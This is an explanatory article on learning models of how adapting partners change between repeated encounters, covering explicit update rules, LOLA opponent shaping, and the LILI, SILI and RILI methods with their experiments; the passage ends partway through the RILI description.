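# Learning How Partners Adapt from Interaction Data

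## Partners who adapt, and the update rules usually assumed for them

Many artificial agents interact repeatedly with people or machines that learn. A warehouse robot may meet the same staff on every shift, and a negotiating program may face the same rival for months. These partners revise their behaviour after each meeting, partly in response to what the agent did, so an approach that worked last week can fail this week. An agent that plans ahead therefore needs a model of how its partners change. Designers have often specified this model in advance as a formula for learning, while another line of research fits it to records of interaction.

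*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an autonomous car and a human driver who share a daily commute. The car's task is to slow the traffic behind it before roadworks. On the first day the car brakes and the driver slows down too. But the driver saw no reason for the braking, so the next time the car brakes, the driver overtakes without hesitation.

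In this example, the car is the ego agent, the agent someone is designing. The driver is its partner; a partner can be human or machine, and can help or compete. One shared drive is an encounter, and many encounters make up a repeated interaction. The driver's strategy is the high-level plan, here to follow or to overtake, that determines how the driver behaves for a while. The driver's adaptation dynamics map that strategy and recent experience to the next strategy. An update rule is a formula for those dynamics that a designer assumes beforehand.

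### The partner as a hidden parameter

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents through trial and reward, usually starts from a Markov decision process. This has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a) that scores each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

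The car's sensors measure speed and steering but not intention, so part of the state is hidden. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent has to keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, and the computation needed to plan over beliefs grows quickly. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) describes an easier case in which tasks differ only in a few numbers, such as the weight and length of the bat a person is swinging. The transition function is T(s′ | s, a, θ), where θ takes a new value at the start of each task and keeps it until the task ends. Once the agent knows θ, the task is an ordinary Markov decision process.

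Research on repeated interaction puts the partner in the place of the bat. From the car's point of view the driver is part of the road, and Xie and colleagues accordingly write the transition function as T(s′ | s, a, zⁱ) and the reward as R(s, zⁱ). Here zⁱ is the latent strategy in encounter i, a short vector of numbers that the agent infers and never observes. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) uses the same construction. What sets the partner apart from the bat is what happens between tasks. The next bat does not depend on how anyone swung the last one, but the driver's next strategy does depend on the last drive:

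zⁱ⁺¹ ~ f(· | zⁱ, τⁱ)

Here τⁱ is the ego agent's record of encounter i (its states, actions and rewards), and f is the adaptation dynamics. The ego agent maximises reward summed over all encounters, so a drive that earns little reward today can still increase the total if it leaves the driver willing to follow tomorrow.

### Four things a partner model can do

Models of partners differ in how much of f they contain, as the example of the commuting driver shows. Suppose the other driver ended up following in 70 of the 100 drives in the car's records. A model of the average partner then predicts a 70% chance of following for every driver on every day. This may work well for strangers, but it is no use for predicting a particular driver who has begun to overtake every morning.

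A model that tracks changes does better. After the first overtaking it revises its estimate of this driver's strategy, and the car stops relying on being followed. It still makes an error at each change, because it detects the change only when a prediction fails. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) develops a method of this kind for Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. A neural network compresses recorded play into latent strategies, and a clustering step sorts these into types. During a game, each type yields a prediction of the partner's next action, and the method moves weight towards the types that predicted well. The method has a guarantee on tracking regret, the agent's extra loss compared with the best sequence of responses picked in hindsight. If that sequence has m segments, the game lasts T steps and there are N candidates, the regret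 grows no faster than the order of √(T(m ln N + m ln(T/m))). For small m, the extra loss per step therefore shrinks as the game goes on. But the guarantee treats the partner's switches as given and doesn't account for the agent's influence on them.

Predicting the next change requires some pattern over time. For example, a driver who has an early shift every other day might overtake on those days and follow on the others. A model of the form f(· | zⁱ), which takes only the last strategy as input, could capture this alternation, and the car could prepare for it. But the car's actions are not an input, so the forecast for tomorrow is the same whatever the car plans to do.

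Only a model that includes τⁱ can tell those plans apart. It might predict that an abrupt stop on a clear road today makes overtaking likely tomorrow, and that gentle slowing keeps the driver behind. The car can then plan its influence by choosing today's braking for its effect on the driver's strategy tomorrow. Agents without such a model also influence people, as the car did on the first day, but they cannot plan to. Xie and colleagues built a method called LILI that can plan its influence, and compared it with versions that lack parts of it.

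### Writing the rule down

An explicit learning-rule model assumes a form for the update rule f and fits a few parameters. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, list a wide range of such rules from earlier robotics work, which models people as updating goals by Bayesian inference, trust by a linear system with random noise, rewards by gradient steps, and preferences by an algorithm for choosing among uncertain options.

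Under Bayesian updating the partner holds a probability b(θ) for each hypothesis θ about the world or the ego agent. After seeing action u in state x, the partner multiplies each probability by how well the hypothesis predicted the action, and rescales:

b′(θ) ∝ P(u | x, θ) b(θ)

Suppose the driver thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the car is sensible and a 0.2 probability that it is erratic. The driver expects a sensible car to brake on a clear road 5% of the time and an erratic one to do so 50% of the time. After one such stop, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the car is sensible to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.10), or about 0.29. After a second stop, it falls to about 0.04. The car can use this rule to calculate, before it brakes, how much confidence the driver would lose. The rule also explains why a driver who has seen the car behave well for a long time is less affected by a bad stop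 than a new driver is. However, the designer has to guess which hypotheses the driver considers and what the driver thinks each one predicts.

A gradient learner keeps one best guess instead of a full set of probabilities, and shifts it a little in the direction that would have made the observation more likely. Tian and colleagues write this update as θ′ = θ + η∇P(u | x; θ), where ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and η is the step size, the only number to fit. The formula is smooth, so a planner can calculate how a small change in the robot's action would alter the person's next guess.

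Bounded-memory adaptation is an update rule that applies directly to strategies. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, developed it for a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. Each can prefer to walk in facing either way, and the robot's preference is better because it gives the robot's sensor a view of the door. Under the rule, the person looks back over only the last k steps, identifies the plan the robot mostly followed, and switches to it with probability α or keeps the old plan with probability 1 − α. The robot has to learn only one thing about a new partner, the person's adaptability α.

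The robot estimates α by disagreeing with the person and observing whether they switch to its preference. It considers five values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and starts by giving them equal probabilities. If a person who has seen the robot's preference refuses once, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, ignoring a small allowance for random actions, and the average α falls from 0.5 to 0.25. After enough refusals, the robot gives way. In an online experiment with 69 participants, 57% of those who worked with this robot ended up using its better strategy, compared with 26% of those whose robot had first learned their preference. Participants also rated the robot as more trustworthy than one that never gave way, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). All participants interacted with the robot through video clips and buttons. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation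 in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) applies the same switching rule to a robot arm that a person steers by joystick, and adds a running estimate of the person's goal because joystick movements are a noisy sign of what someone wants.

Rules of this type still appear in recent work. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025) review human-agent co-adaptation and name the bounded-memory model as a guide for the field. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) specifies by hand four partner types (cooperator, reciprocator, exploiter and random) and three stances (trusting, neutral and hostile).

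### Learning with the other's learning in view

Where the partner is itself a learning program, the assumed rule can enter the ego agent's own training. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call their method LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the returns each agent expects. A naive learner treats the other as fixed and climbs its own return, θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁, where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁ and δ a step size. A LOLA agent maximises its return after the partner's next learning step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), and takes that step to be a naive one, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. Approximating for small steps gives

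θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The last term is the product of two parts. ∇₂V₁ measures how the ego agent's return would change if the partner's parameters changed, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the partner's learning step would change if the ego agent's parameters changed. The term comes from differentiating through the partner's update, and it pushes the ego agent towards behaviour that makes the partner learn something useful to the ego agent.

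The test case was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get −1 each, two who defect get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other gets −3. With exact gradients, pairs of naive learners ended at an average of −1.98 per round, which is nearly constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and learned tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) without being programmed to play it. They played it with a probability of 81%, against 20.8% for the naive pairs.

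The basic method needs the partner's parameters, which a person cannot provide. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating them from observed behaviour in a game where two agents collect coloured coins and cooperate by not taking coins of the other's colour. Agents that read the parameters directly took their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that used estimates.

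A second difficulty is the assumption that the partner takes a naive learning step. As *COLA* (2022) points out, this is false whenever the partner learns differently, as another LOLA agent does, and the assumed learning rate may also differ from the real one. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to agents that press ahead because they expect the opponent to respond. Later work amended the method, and *LOQA* (2024) replaced the gradient learner with another assumed rule, Q-learning, in which the opponent estimates the value of each action.

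How much an agent loses by assuming a false update rule depends on the game. In a further experiment by Foerster and colleagues, two LOLA agents, each wrongly treating the other as a naive learner, scored −1.04 each. Replacing one of them with an agent that correctly assumed a LOLA partner slightly lowered both scores, to −1.17 for the new agent and −1.14 for its partner.

### What a wrong rule does to a plan

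Elsewhere, assuming the wrong update rule can cause large errors, as a small example shows. A partner's trust in the ego agent is a number q between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.2, and each friendly act moves it from q to q + a(1 − q). The partner cooperates once q reaches 0.6. If a = 0.5, one friendly act raises trust to 0.6, so the partner cooperates. If a = 0.1, one act raises it only to 0.28, and it takes seven acts for the partner to cooperate.

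Suppose the ego agent loses 1 point for each friendly act. A joint attempt, which relies on the partner, earns 2 points if the partner cooperates and loses 3 if not, and a failed attempt leaves trust unchanged. Over ten encounters, an agent that assumes a = 0.5 plans one friendly act and nine joint attempts, and expects to score 17. If a is actually 0.1, its prediction of trust is off by 0.32 and the same plan scores −28. Seven friendly acts followed by three joint attempts would score −1, so the ego agent would do better to do nothing with this partner.

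An agent that refits a after the first refusal would lose only 4 points before it stopped, so data can correct a wrong parameter. A wrong formula is harder to correct. Consider a partner who learns only from surprises. Let q be the partner's own estimate of the chance of a friendly act, so that 1 − q measures how surprising one is, and let trust move by the same formula with a = 0.1, but only while the surprise exceeds 0.5. Trust then climbs through 0.28, 0.35, 0.42 and 0.48 to 0.53 and stops there, so this partner never cooperates, however many friendly acts follow. The original formula cannot produce this history, because any a above zero eventually carries trust past 0.6, and a = 0 leaves it at 0.2. This is misspecification, the case in which no setting of a model's parameters matches the real partner. It is easy to miss here because the first five steps fit a = 0.1 exactly. Even an agent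 that could read the partner's trust directly would be sure that two more friendly acts would bring cooperation.

Tian and colleagues include a learner of this kind among their simulated people. Their threshold learner takes the gradient step above only when the gradient's size exceeds a limit ε, and otherwise learns nothing.

Experiments with real participants have also shown some assumed rules to be wrong. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues had 60 people clear a table with a robot over three rounds. Participants did not know that the robot could knock a bin off the table when reaching for the near bottle, or that it could not lift the far bottle when that bottle was full of water. For some participants, the robot's planner assumed complete adaptation, in which a person who sees one failure might learn all the robot's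 limits. For the others, it assumed that people learn only about the action they have just watched. Reward was 42% higher under the second assumption when the robot had to guess what people had learned, and 52% higher when the experimenter asked participants what they had learned and told the robot.

The gap arose because the complete-adaptation rule assumed that failing with the near bottle would teach people all the robot's limits at little loss. The robot therefore chose that failure first and went for both bottles in the second round, but six of ten participants had not worked out that they should empty the far one. The model had overstated the value of the action the planner chose. The better rule was also inaccurate, putting the chance of learning at 0.9 when 73% of participants had learned by the second round. In simulations, the gap between the two rules narrowed over long interactions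 because people eventually learn the robot's limits anyway.

In a pilot of the table-carrying robot with 30 participants, Nikolaidis and colleagues set the memory k to one step. In 23% of the samples, the person and the robot kept switching to each other's plan at the same time. When a stubborn participant went back to the original plan, it matched the plan the robot had just tried, so the robot treated the return as evidence of adaptability. Increasing the memory to three steps removed this error.

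After the table task, some participants met the robot again in a hallway, where one of the two had to step aside. Of those who had not adapted the first time, 79% did not adapt in the hallway either. Stable stubbornness could explain that figure by itself, and behaviour in the first task accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the second. But several participants said they had seen the robot give way before and expected it to do so again. The model treats α as a trait of the person, and no value of k would let it represent people learning to hold out because the robot had given way.

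### The case for learning the dynamics

A learned dynamics model fits f to data using a flexible function, usually a neural network, instead of assuming a formula for it. The argument for this has four premises.

First, nobody knows which update rule people actually follow. Tian and colleagues note that people depart from Bayesian inference in many ways: they may follow gradients, ignore part of what they see, or systematically over- and underestimate. The researchers prefer to treat human learning as an unknown system to be identified from data, and accept that the result will hold only for the task in which the data were collected.

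Second, people differ. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) reports large variability between the people studied. Explicit models can account for some of this by giving each person a separate α, but they cannot represent people who follow different rules, or one person who changes rules. *RILI* (2022) and *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) both allow for these cases.

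Third, planning amplifies errors. A planner searches for the actions that look best under its model, and these are often the ones whose value the model overestimates, as happened with the near bottle.

The last of the four premises, that data can reveal the partner's update rule, is the least secure. In an encouraging precedent from physics, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris fitted their hidden-parameter model to a cart balancing poles of different masses and lengths. Given 50 data points on a new pole, the model predicted the motion with an average squared error of 0.00026, compared with 0.0084 for a model that had only those 50 points. However, a single model of all the earlier data, which ignored the differences between poles, did almost as well, at 0.00027. Unlike a pole, an adapting partner also changes in response to past interactions, and the data show only how it responded to what the ego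 agent happened to do.

The failures above don't prove that a neural network would have done better. The remedy was a better formula in the table-clearing study and a longer memory in the table-carrying study. The researchers found both by thinking about what their participants were doing. The case for learned dynamics is stronger when nobody can guess in advance how partners adapt, or when each partner would require a different guess.

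## Learning a partner's hidden strategy and how it changes between encounters

Xie and colleagues' method, Learning and Influencing Latent Intent (LILI), trains an ego agent using only τⁱ, its own record of each encounter. From these records, the agent learns to predict the partner's next strategy and, at the same time, learns a policy for responding to the prediction. It is not told how the partner updates its strategy or which strategies are possible, and it cannot observe the partner's intentions.

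### Predicting the next strategy

A neural network called the encoder takes the record of the last encounter, τⁱ⁻¹, and predicts the partner's strategy in encounter i as a short vector, zⁱ. For the car and the commuting driver, it takes the record of Monday's drive and outputs a few numbers that stand for "will follow" or "will overtake" on Tuesday.

Nobody observes the driver's strategy, so there are no correct answers to train the encoder on. LILI therefore adds a second network, the decoder, which takes zⁱ together with a state and an action from encounter i and predicts the next state and the reward. Tuesday's record shows whether those predictions were right. With φ for the encoder's weights and ψ for the decoder's, training looks for the values of φ and ψ that

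maximise Σᵢ Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁ⁱ, rₜⁱ | sₜⁱ, aₜⁱ, τⁱ⁻¹)

Here p is the probability that the two networks together assign to the state and reward that actually followed, t counts the time steps within an encounter, and i numbers the encounters, starting from the second. The decoder gets information about Monday only through zⁱ, so training can raise p only by encoding in those few numbers whatever in Monday's drive helps predict Tuesday's.

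The vector describes only the partner's effect on the ego agent, not the partner's whole plan. Two strategies that always lead to the same states and rewards can have the same vector, even if the driver thinks of them as different. The vector's values have no fixed meaning, so a second training run could represent "will overtake" with different values.

The adaptation dynamics f(· | zⁱ, τⁱ) depend on both the partner's current strategy and the last encounter, but the encoder receives only the record of that encounter. This loses nothing if the record reveals the strategy. For example, if each reward is the distance to a hidden object, rewards from a few different spots are enough to locate it. In traffic, the record may reveal much less. If the car never brakes on Monday, Monday's record doesn't show whether the driver would have followed or overtaken. A model that also took the old strategy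 as an input could use what it had learned on Friday, but LILI's encoder has to make its forecast from Monday's record alone. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, which makes the same simplification, reports that it often works well in practice.

The last component is the policy π(a | s, zⁱ), which chooses an action from the current state and the predicted strategy. LILI trains it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a policy alongside an estimate of long-run reward. According to the project page, *latent strategies*, training draws pairs of consecutive encounters from memory and fits the encoder and decoder to each pair while reinforcement learning improves the policy. The agent no longer needs the decoder once it is acting. LILI doesn't search through possible futures as a planner does, so any foresight it has comes from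 what the policy learned during training.

### Influence from long-term reward

The policy's weights θ are chosen by reinforcement learning to

maximise Σᵢ γⁱ E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, zⁱ) ]

where γ is the discount factor, the inner sum is the reward within one encounter, and the outer sum adds up the encounters. No term in this objective mentions influence. But an action that leaves the partner in a convenient strategy raises later terms of the outer sum, and reinforcement learning can discover this.

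Xie and colleagues also trained a greedy version without the outer sum, which they call LILI (no influence). It has the same encoder and can predict the partner equally well, but it maximises the reward of each encounter separately, so it isn't trained to influence which strategy the partner uses next.

The difference shows up in a game where the agent chases a target it cannot see. The target sits on a circle, and the agent's reward at each time step is minus its distance from the target. Between encounters the target moves 0.2 radians along the circle, in one direction if the agent stopped inside the circle and in the other if it stopped outside. The agent starts each encounter away from the centre, so some target positions are closer to it than others.

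SAC without a partner model learned to go to the centre of the circle every time. Without information about the target's location, this is sensible because the centre has the smallest average distance to the points on the circle. Another baseline, LILAC, models the partner as changing independently of what the ego agent does. Its predictions were inaccurate because the direction of the target's next move depends on where the ego agent stopped.

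Greedy LILI predicted the target's position correctly and went there. If such an agent always stops just short of the circle, the target moves in the same direction each time and completes a lap in about 31 encounters, with the agent chasing it. Full LILI trapped the target at the top of the circle, the point nearest the agent's starting position, and *latent strategies* reports that full LILI received the highest rewards there. The agent can hold the target in place by ending one encounter inside the circle and the next outside it, so that the target steps back and forth.

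By a rough calculation, trapping the target near the top about halves its average distance from the agent at the start of each encounter. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the agent starts halfway between the centre and the top, as it does in a later version of the game. A target trapped within one step of the top is then 0.50 to 0.52 away at the start of each encounter, while one that travels round the whole circle is 1.06 away on average. The agent sacrifices almost nothing to steer the target, because the target lies on the circle itself and the agent can stop just to either side of it. The game therefore shows that long-term reward can produce influence, but it is an easy case.

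In two further simulations, all of the partner's strategies were equally useful to the agent, so full LILI had nothing to gain by influencing the partner and behaved like the greedy version. In a lunar lander task, the landing target alternated between two places. SAC landed between them, while LILI landed on the correct side. In a driving task, SAC always moved to the left lane, even when the other car did too, while LILI moved to whichever lane the other car would leave free.

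Influence is harder to learn when the reward comes only after a long wait. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) tested LILI in a repeated game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to choose the same concert but prefer different composers. The ego agent prefers Bach. Its partner is a Q-learner that starts with a higher value estimate for Stravinsky. If the ego agent keeps choosing Bach, it earns nothing until the partner's estimate for Stravinsky drops far enough for the partner to switch. After that, the ego agent earns 2 per round. LILI often settled for Stravinsky instead.

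Discounting helps to explain why. If agreeing on Stravinsky earns the ego agent 1 per round, then waiting n rounds for Bach is worthwhile only when 2γⁿ is greater than 1. With γ = 0.9 the agent should wait for at most 6 rounds, and with γ = 0.99 for at most 68. Kim and colleagues found that raising γ did not solve the problem, since LILI fell short of the best outcome at every value they tried and its learning became unstable as γ approached 1. Their method maximises average reward over an unlimited future, so a wait of any finite length does not lower that average. It consistently reached agreement on Bach. In simulated sumo between two ant-shaped robots, it beat LILI in 60.6% of bouts.

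### Air hockey against a robot and a person

Xie and colleagues also tried LILI on physical robots playing air hockey. One robot shot to the left, middle or right, always aiming away from where the other had last blocked. The blocking robot, which was the ego agent, could observe the puck's vertical position but not where the shooter was aiming. It received a bonus for blocking on the left.

LILI blocked 91% of shots, compared with 44% for SAC without a partner model. Against the greedy version, the shooter spread its shots evenly over the three directions, so about a third went left. Full LILI raised that share to 41% by drawing the shooter into alternating between left and middle. The highest possible share was 50%, because the shooter never aims where the agent has just blocked. The average reward per shot was 1.0 for the greedy version and 1.15 for the full one, each with a margin of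 0.05.

The researchers had meant to test full LILI against people as well. But the policy it had learned against the robot was too brittle to carry over to human opponents, according to a Stanford AI Lab account of the project. They tested the greedy version instead. One expert player took 40 shots against each method, and greedy LILI blocked 73% of them, compared with 45% for SAC.

With 40 shots each, the standard error of this difference is about 11 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points. The human player followed the same pattern of shots as the robot, and the only new element was imperfect human aim. The result shows that the learned predictions still work when a person carries out a known strategy somewhat imprecisely. It doesn't show that LILI can learn how people choose their strategies, and the test didn't measure whether LILI can influence them.

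The noise in a person's aim was enough of a problem that Xie and colleagues studied noise separately in simulations, where LILI's performance fell as the partner's behaviour became noisier. Noise can harm influence more than prediction, because the benefit of influence arrives one or more encounters later and depends on the partner reacting as expected. If the target takes an unexpected step in the moving-target game, the greedy agent has one poor encounter, but the full agent may also have to bring the target back to the top.

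### A reward for keeping the partner still

Full LILI has to learn how the partner changes, which response suits each strategy, and which strategies are worth steering towards, all from the same rewards. Wang, Shih and colleagues proposed to make this easier in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*. If the agent can get its partner to stick to one strategy, it needs to learn only one response. Their method, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), keeps LILI's encoder and decoder and changes the reward to

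R_total = (1 − β) R_task − β d(zⁱ, zⁱ⁻¹)

where d is the distance between the last two predicted strategies and β is a weight between 0 and 1. The policy receives both predictions as inputs, since the stability term depends on both.

That distance is hard to measure because the numbers in a latent vector have no fixed scale. In most of their tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore made the encoder sort strategies into a limited number of categories, so the distance is 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. They found that this gave a more consistent signal than ordinary distances between vectors, though it can't distinguish a small change from a large one.

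SILI always compares one encounter with the next, unlike a method called SMiRL, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has often visited before. A partner who keeps switching between two familiar strategies is hard to coordinate with. SMiRL does little to discourage this because both strategies are familiar, while SILI penalises every switch.

All seven of SILI's test tasks were simulations. Four changed the circle game's rule so that the target stayed in place for the next encounter if the agent stopped outside the circle, and moved on if the agent stopped inside. SILI learned to stop outside. In the version with three target positions, it matched an oracle, an agent told the partner's true strategy. In that version, the agent did not learn to stabilise its partner when the weight β was below about 0.4, and it neglected the task when β was above about 0.8. The main experiments used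 0.5.

In the driving task, a fast car had to pass a slower one before a hazard in the middle lane. If the fast car moved left early enough, the slower driver moved to the right lane in the next encounter. Otherwise, the slower driver cut into whichever lane the fast car had last used. SILI learned to pass early on the left every time, which established a convention between the two cars. It was the only method that learned to avoid all collisions.

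The clearest case for a separate stability reward is a communication task. A speaker knows which of three places is the goal and sends the ego agent a message, but the agent has to work out what the messages mean. If the agent passes close to the speaker, the speaker keeps the same code for the next encounter. If not, the code changes with a probability of one half. Passing close to the speaker is a detour that lowers the agent's immediate reward, and it brings no benefit until the agent has had time to learn the code.

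LILI found the detour by chance after about 1,250 encounters, but its task reward dropped and it abandoned the detour. SILI, which is rewarded for the stability itself, adopted the detour after about 250 encounters and then learned the code. It did better than the oracle, for which access to the speaker's current code was of limited use because it still had to learn what each code meant while the codes kept changing.

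Long-term reward should in principle have led LILI to the same behaviour, since the detour eventually gains more reward than it loses. The stability reward helps guide the agent before that gain appears, but it can also guide the agent wrongly.

### A partner who is stable in a bad strategy

The driver who overtakes every morning is perfectly stable, so the car incurs no stability penalty even though it fails at its task of slowing the traffic. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and say that stabilising does no harm in the long run if the agent can keep the partner in a strategy that is worth at least as much to the agent as any other. In most of their tasks all strategies are equally good, so the condition is met wherever the agent can keep the partner's strategy fixed.

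Suppose the condition fails and the agent can act in one of two ways. The first keeps the partner in a single strategy, and the agent earns 2 per time step. The second makes the partner alternate between two strategies, and the agent earns 2 + g per time step if it predicts the alternation correctly. If every change of strategy counts as a distance of 1, the total reward per step is 2(1 − β) for the stable partner and (2 + g)(1 − β) − β for the alternating one. SILI then favours the stable partner whenever g is smaller than β/(1 − β). It gives up any gain of less than 1 point per step when β = 0.5, and any gain of less than 4 when β = 0.8.

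How serious this is depends on the scale of the task reward. In SILI's driving task, the reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the car gets no more total reward for always avoiding a partner who changes lanes in every encounter than for always hitting one who stays in the same lane. This did not cause trouble in the experiment, because a driver who always takes the same lane is easy to avoid.

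The agent has better prospects if a good strategy is also stable and the partner is merely stuck in a worse one. Moving the partner to the better strategy incurs the stability penalty for a single encounter, while the gain continues in every later one. With β = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9 between encounters, the move is worthwhile if the better strategy earns more than 0.1 extra per step. But the agent first has to find a way to make this move. It incurs the penalty for each failed attempt that changes the partner's strategy, and at every stage of a route through several intermediate strategies.

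One of the circle tasks comes close to this test. Two of the target's possible positions were near the agent's starting point but unstable, and a third was stable but farther away. SILI chose the distant position and earned more reward than the baselines, which pursued the near ones without success. Stability was worth the extra distance here because the baselines could not track the changes. An agent that could predict the changes well would have had less reason to accept the more distant position.

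*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people do settle into strategies that are bad for a robot. In the study, 30 people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals while a robot car tried to merge into their lane, 20 times in a row with each of three controllers. When the robot was predictable and accommodating, people learned to take advantage of it and yielded less and less. A controller designed to be unpredictable kept them yielding. In a situation like this, a robot that aims for a partner with a stable strategy could end up with one who consistently refuses to let it in.

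However, people trusted the unpredictable controller less, giving it a median trust rating of 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the predictable one. People yielded to a third controller, which switched between the two modes, about as much as to the unpredictable one, and gave it a median trust rating of 3.

### Three assumptions behind both methods

LILI and SILI assume that the partner's strategy stays fixed throughout each encounter, but real drivers can change their minds halfway through a merge. In the communication task, the speaker's strategy could change during an encounter, but the agent was told whenever it did. Mun and colleagues drop the assumption altogether. At every time step, their controller updates its estimates of the driver's fast-changing strategy (how much the driver currently values progress over safety) and slow-changing belief about whether the robot will yield. They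 could do this because they returned to explicit rules, specifying by hand how the belief shapes the strategy.

Both methods also assume that the partner's next strategy depends on nothing before the last encounter, because the encoder receives only that encounter. Xie and colleagues tested LILI with partners whose behaviour depended on the last 3 to 11 encounters, and its performance fell.

For example, a partner might respond to whatever the agent did in most of the last k encounters. If the agent's past choices were independent and evenly split between two options, the latest choice alone would predict the partner's response correctly 75% of the time for k = 3, but only 62% of the time for k = 11, compared with 50% for random guessing. A longer memory also makes the partner harder to influence, since a single encounter seldom changes the majority and the agent may have to repeat a choice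 several times before the partner's response changes. One remedy is to give the encoder a longer record, but it then has more to learn from the same number of encounters.

The third assumption, that every partner follows the same dynamics, causes the most trouble with people. If two partners react to the same encounter in opposite ways, their records of that encounter can still be identical. The encoder then has to give both the same forecast, which is at best a compromise. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* tested simulated partners that had a 1% chance of changing their dynamics after each encounter. LILI and SILI both did about as well as SAC, which has no partner model. After this training, LILI could no longer trap the moving target, even when the target followed the original rule, and instead stopped inside the circle every time.

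The same compromise appeared in a study with 11 human participants, in which a robot arm had to pick the same block as its human partner from a set of five. The robot had trained with three kinds of simulated partners, which copied, avoided or ignored its last choice. LILI picked the middle block 86.7% of the time, although its human partners chose that block only 33.6% of the time. The robot's reward depended on how far its hand was from the person's block, so the middle was the safest choice for an agent that could not tell what the person would do. LILI did best with two participants who copied its choices, because they ended up picking the middle block too.

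SILI had similar difficulties in *RILI*, where a robot pushed four blocks towards a person, who then built a tower from them. The robot's goal was a particular tower. People used the blocks' distances to decide the stacking order, so the robot could influence them by placing some blocks closer than others. Eighteen participants worked with either SILI or the paper's new method, also called RILI, which infers from several past encounters which dynamics a partner is following. Over 35 towers per person, SILI's rewards fluctuated without settling at a high level. It often left all four blocks at about the same distance, and people then built towers in no particular order. Before the study, SILI had trained with simulated partners who built from the bottom up, from the top down and from the middle out. Equal spacing was probably a compromise between them, but it gave the participants no cue about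 the order.

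## Partners who differ in how they change

LILI and SILI ended up with compromises because they infer only a partner's strategy, and partners with the same strategy can act differently in the next encounter. Suppose a robot and a person each pick one block from a row of five, and the robot's reward increases as its hand gets closer to the person's block. In the last encounter, the person picked block 2 and the robot picked block 4. A collaborative partner copies the robot's last choice and picks block 4 next. A competitive partner moves as far from that choice as possible and picks block 1. An indifferent partner takes the next block in the row, block 3, regardless of what the robot did.

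These three builders have the same strategy and experience, so no single function f(· | zⁱ, τⁱ) can predict all of them. Each follows its own version, fₚ(· | zⁱ, τⁱ), where p is the partner's adaptation type. This type is a second hidden quantity, which determines how the partner gets from one strategy to the next. A person may change strategy after every encounter and still keep the same type for months.

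An agent can infer a partner's type from a series of encounters, though some encounters are uninformative. For example, if the robot had picked block 3 instead of block 4, the collaborative and the indifferent builder would both have picked block 3 next.

A robot can benefit from knowing the person's type even when it already knows which block they will pick next. Suppose block 5 is the easiest for the robot to reach, and the robot earns a bonus whenever the person picks it. The robot can get a collaborative builder to pick block 5 by picking block 5 itself, and a competitive builder to do so by picking block 1. Neither choice influences an indifferent builder, so the robot does best to match each block that builder picks.

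### Inferring the type from past encounters

Parekh, Habibian and Losey developed a method called RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent) for partners who differ in this way. The first version, described in *RILI*, trains one network to predict the partner's next latent strategy from records of the last four encounters. Four encounters are often enough to show whether a person copies, avoids or ignores the robot, so the network can make different forecasts for different types of partner. But the policy receives only the forecast. If two builders are both about to pick block 3, the policy can receive the same forecast for both, even though one will copy the robot afterwards and the other will avoid it.

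In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey give the type a vector of its own. Their version uses four networks to model the partner:

- The strategy encoder takes τⁱ, the record of the encounter that has just ended, and infers the strategy zⁱ that the partner used in it.
- The dynamics encoder takes the last four of these strategies and outputs a vector p for the partner's type.
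- The predictor combines p, zⁱ and τⁱ into a forecast of the next strategy, ẑⁱ⁺¹.
- The decoder takes a strategy, together with the ego agent's own states and actions in an encounter (written ξ), and predicts the agent's reward at each step.

As in LILI, the networks learn from the decoder's prediction errors. With rⁱ for the rewards in encounter i and D for the decoder, training minimises

‖rⁱ − D(ξⁱ, zⁱ)‖ + ‖rⁱ⁺¹ − D(ξⁱ⁺¹, ẑⁱ⁺¹)‖

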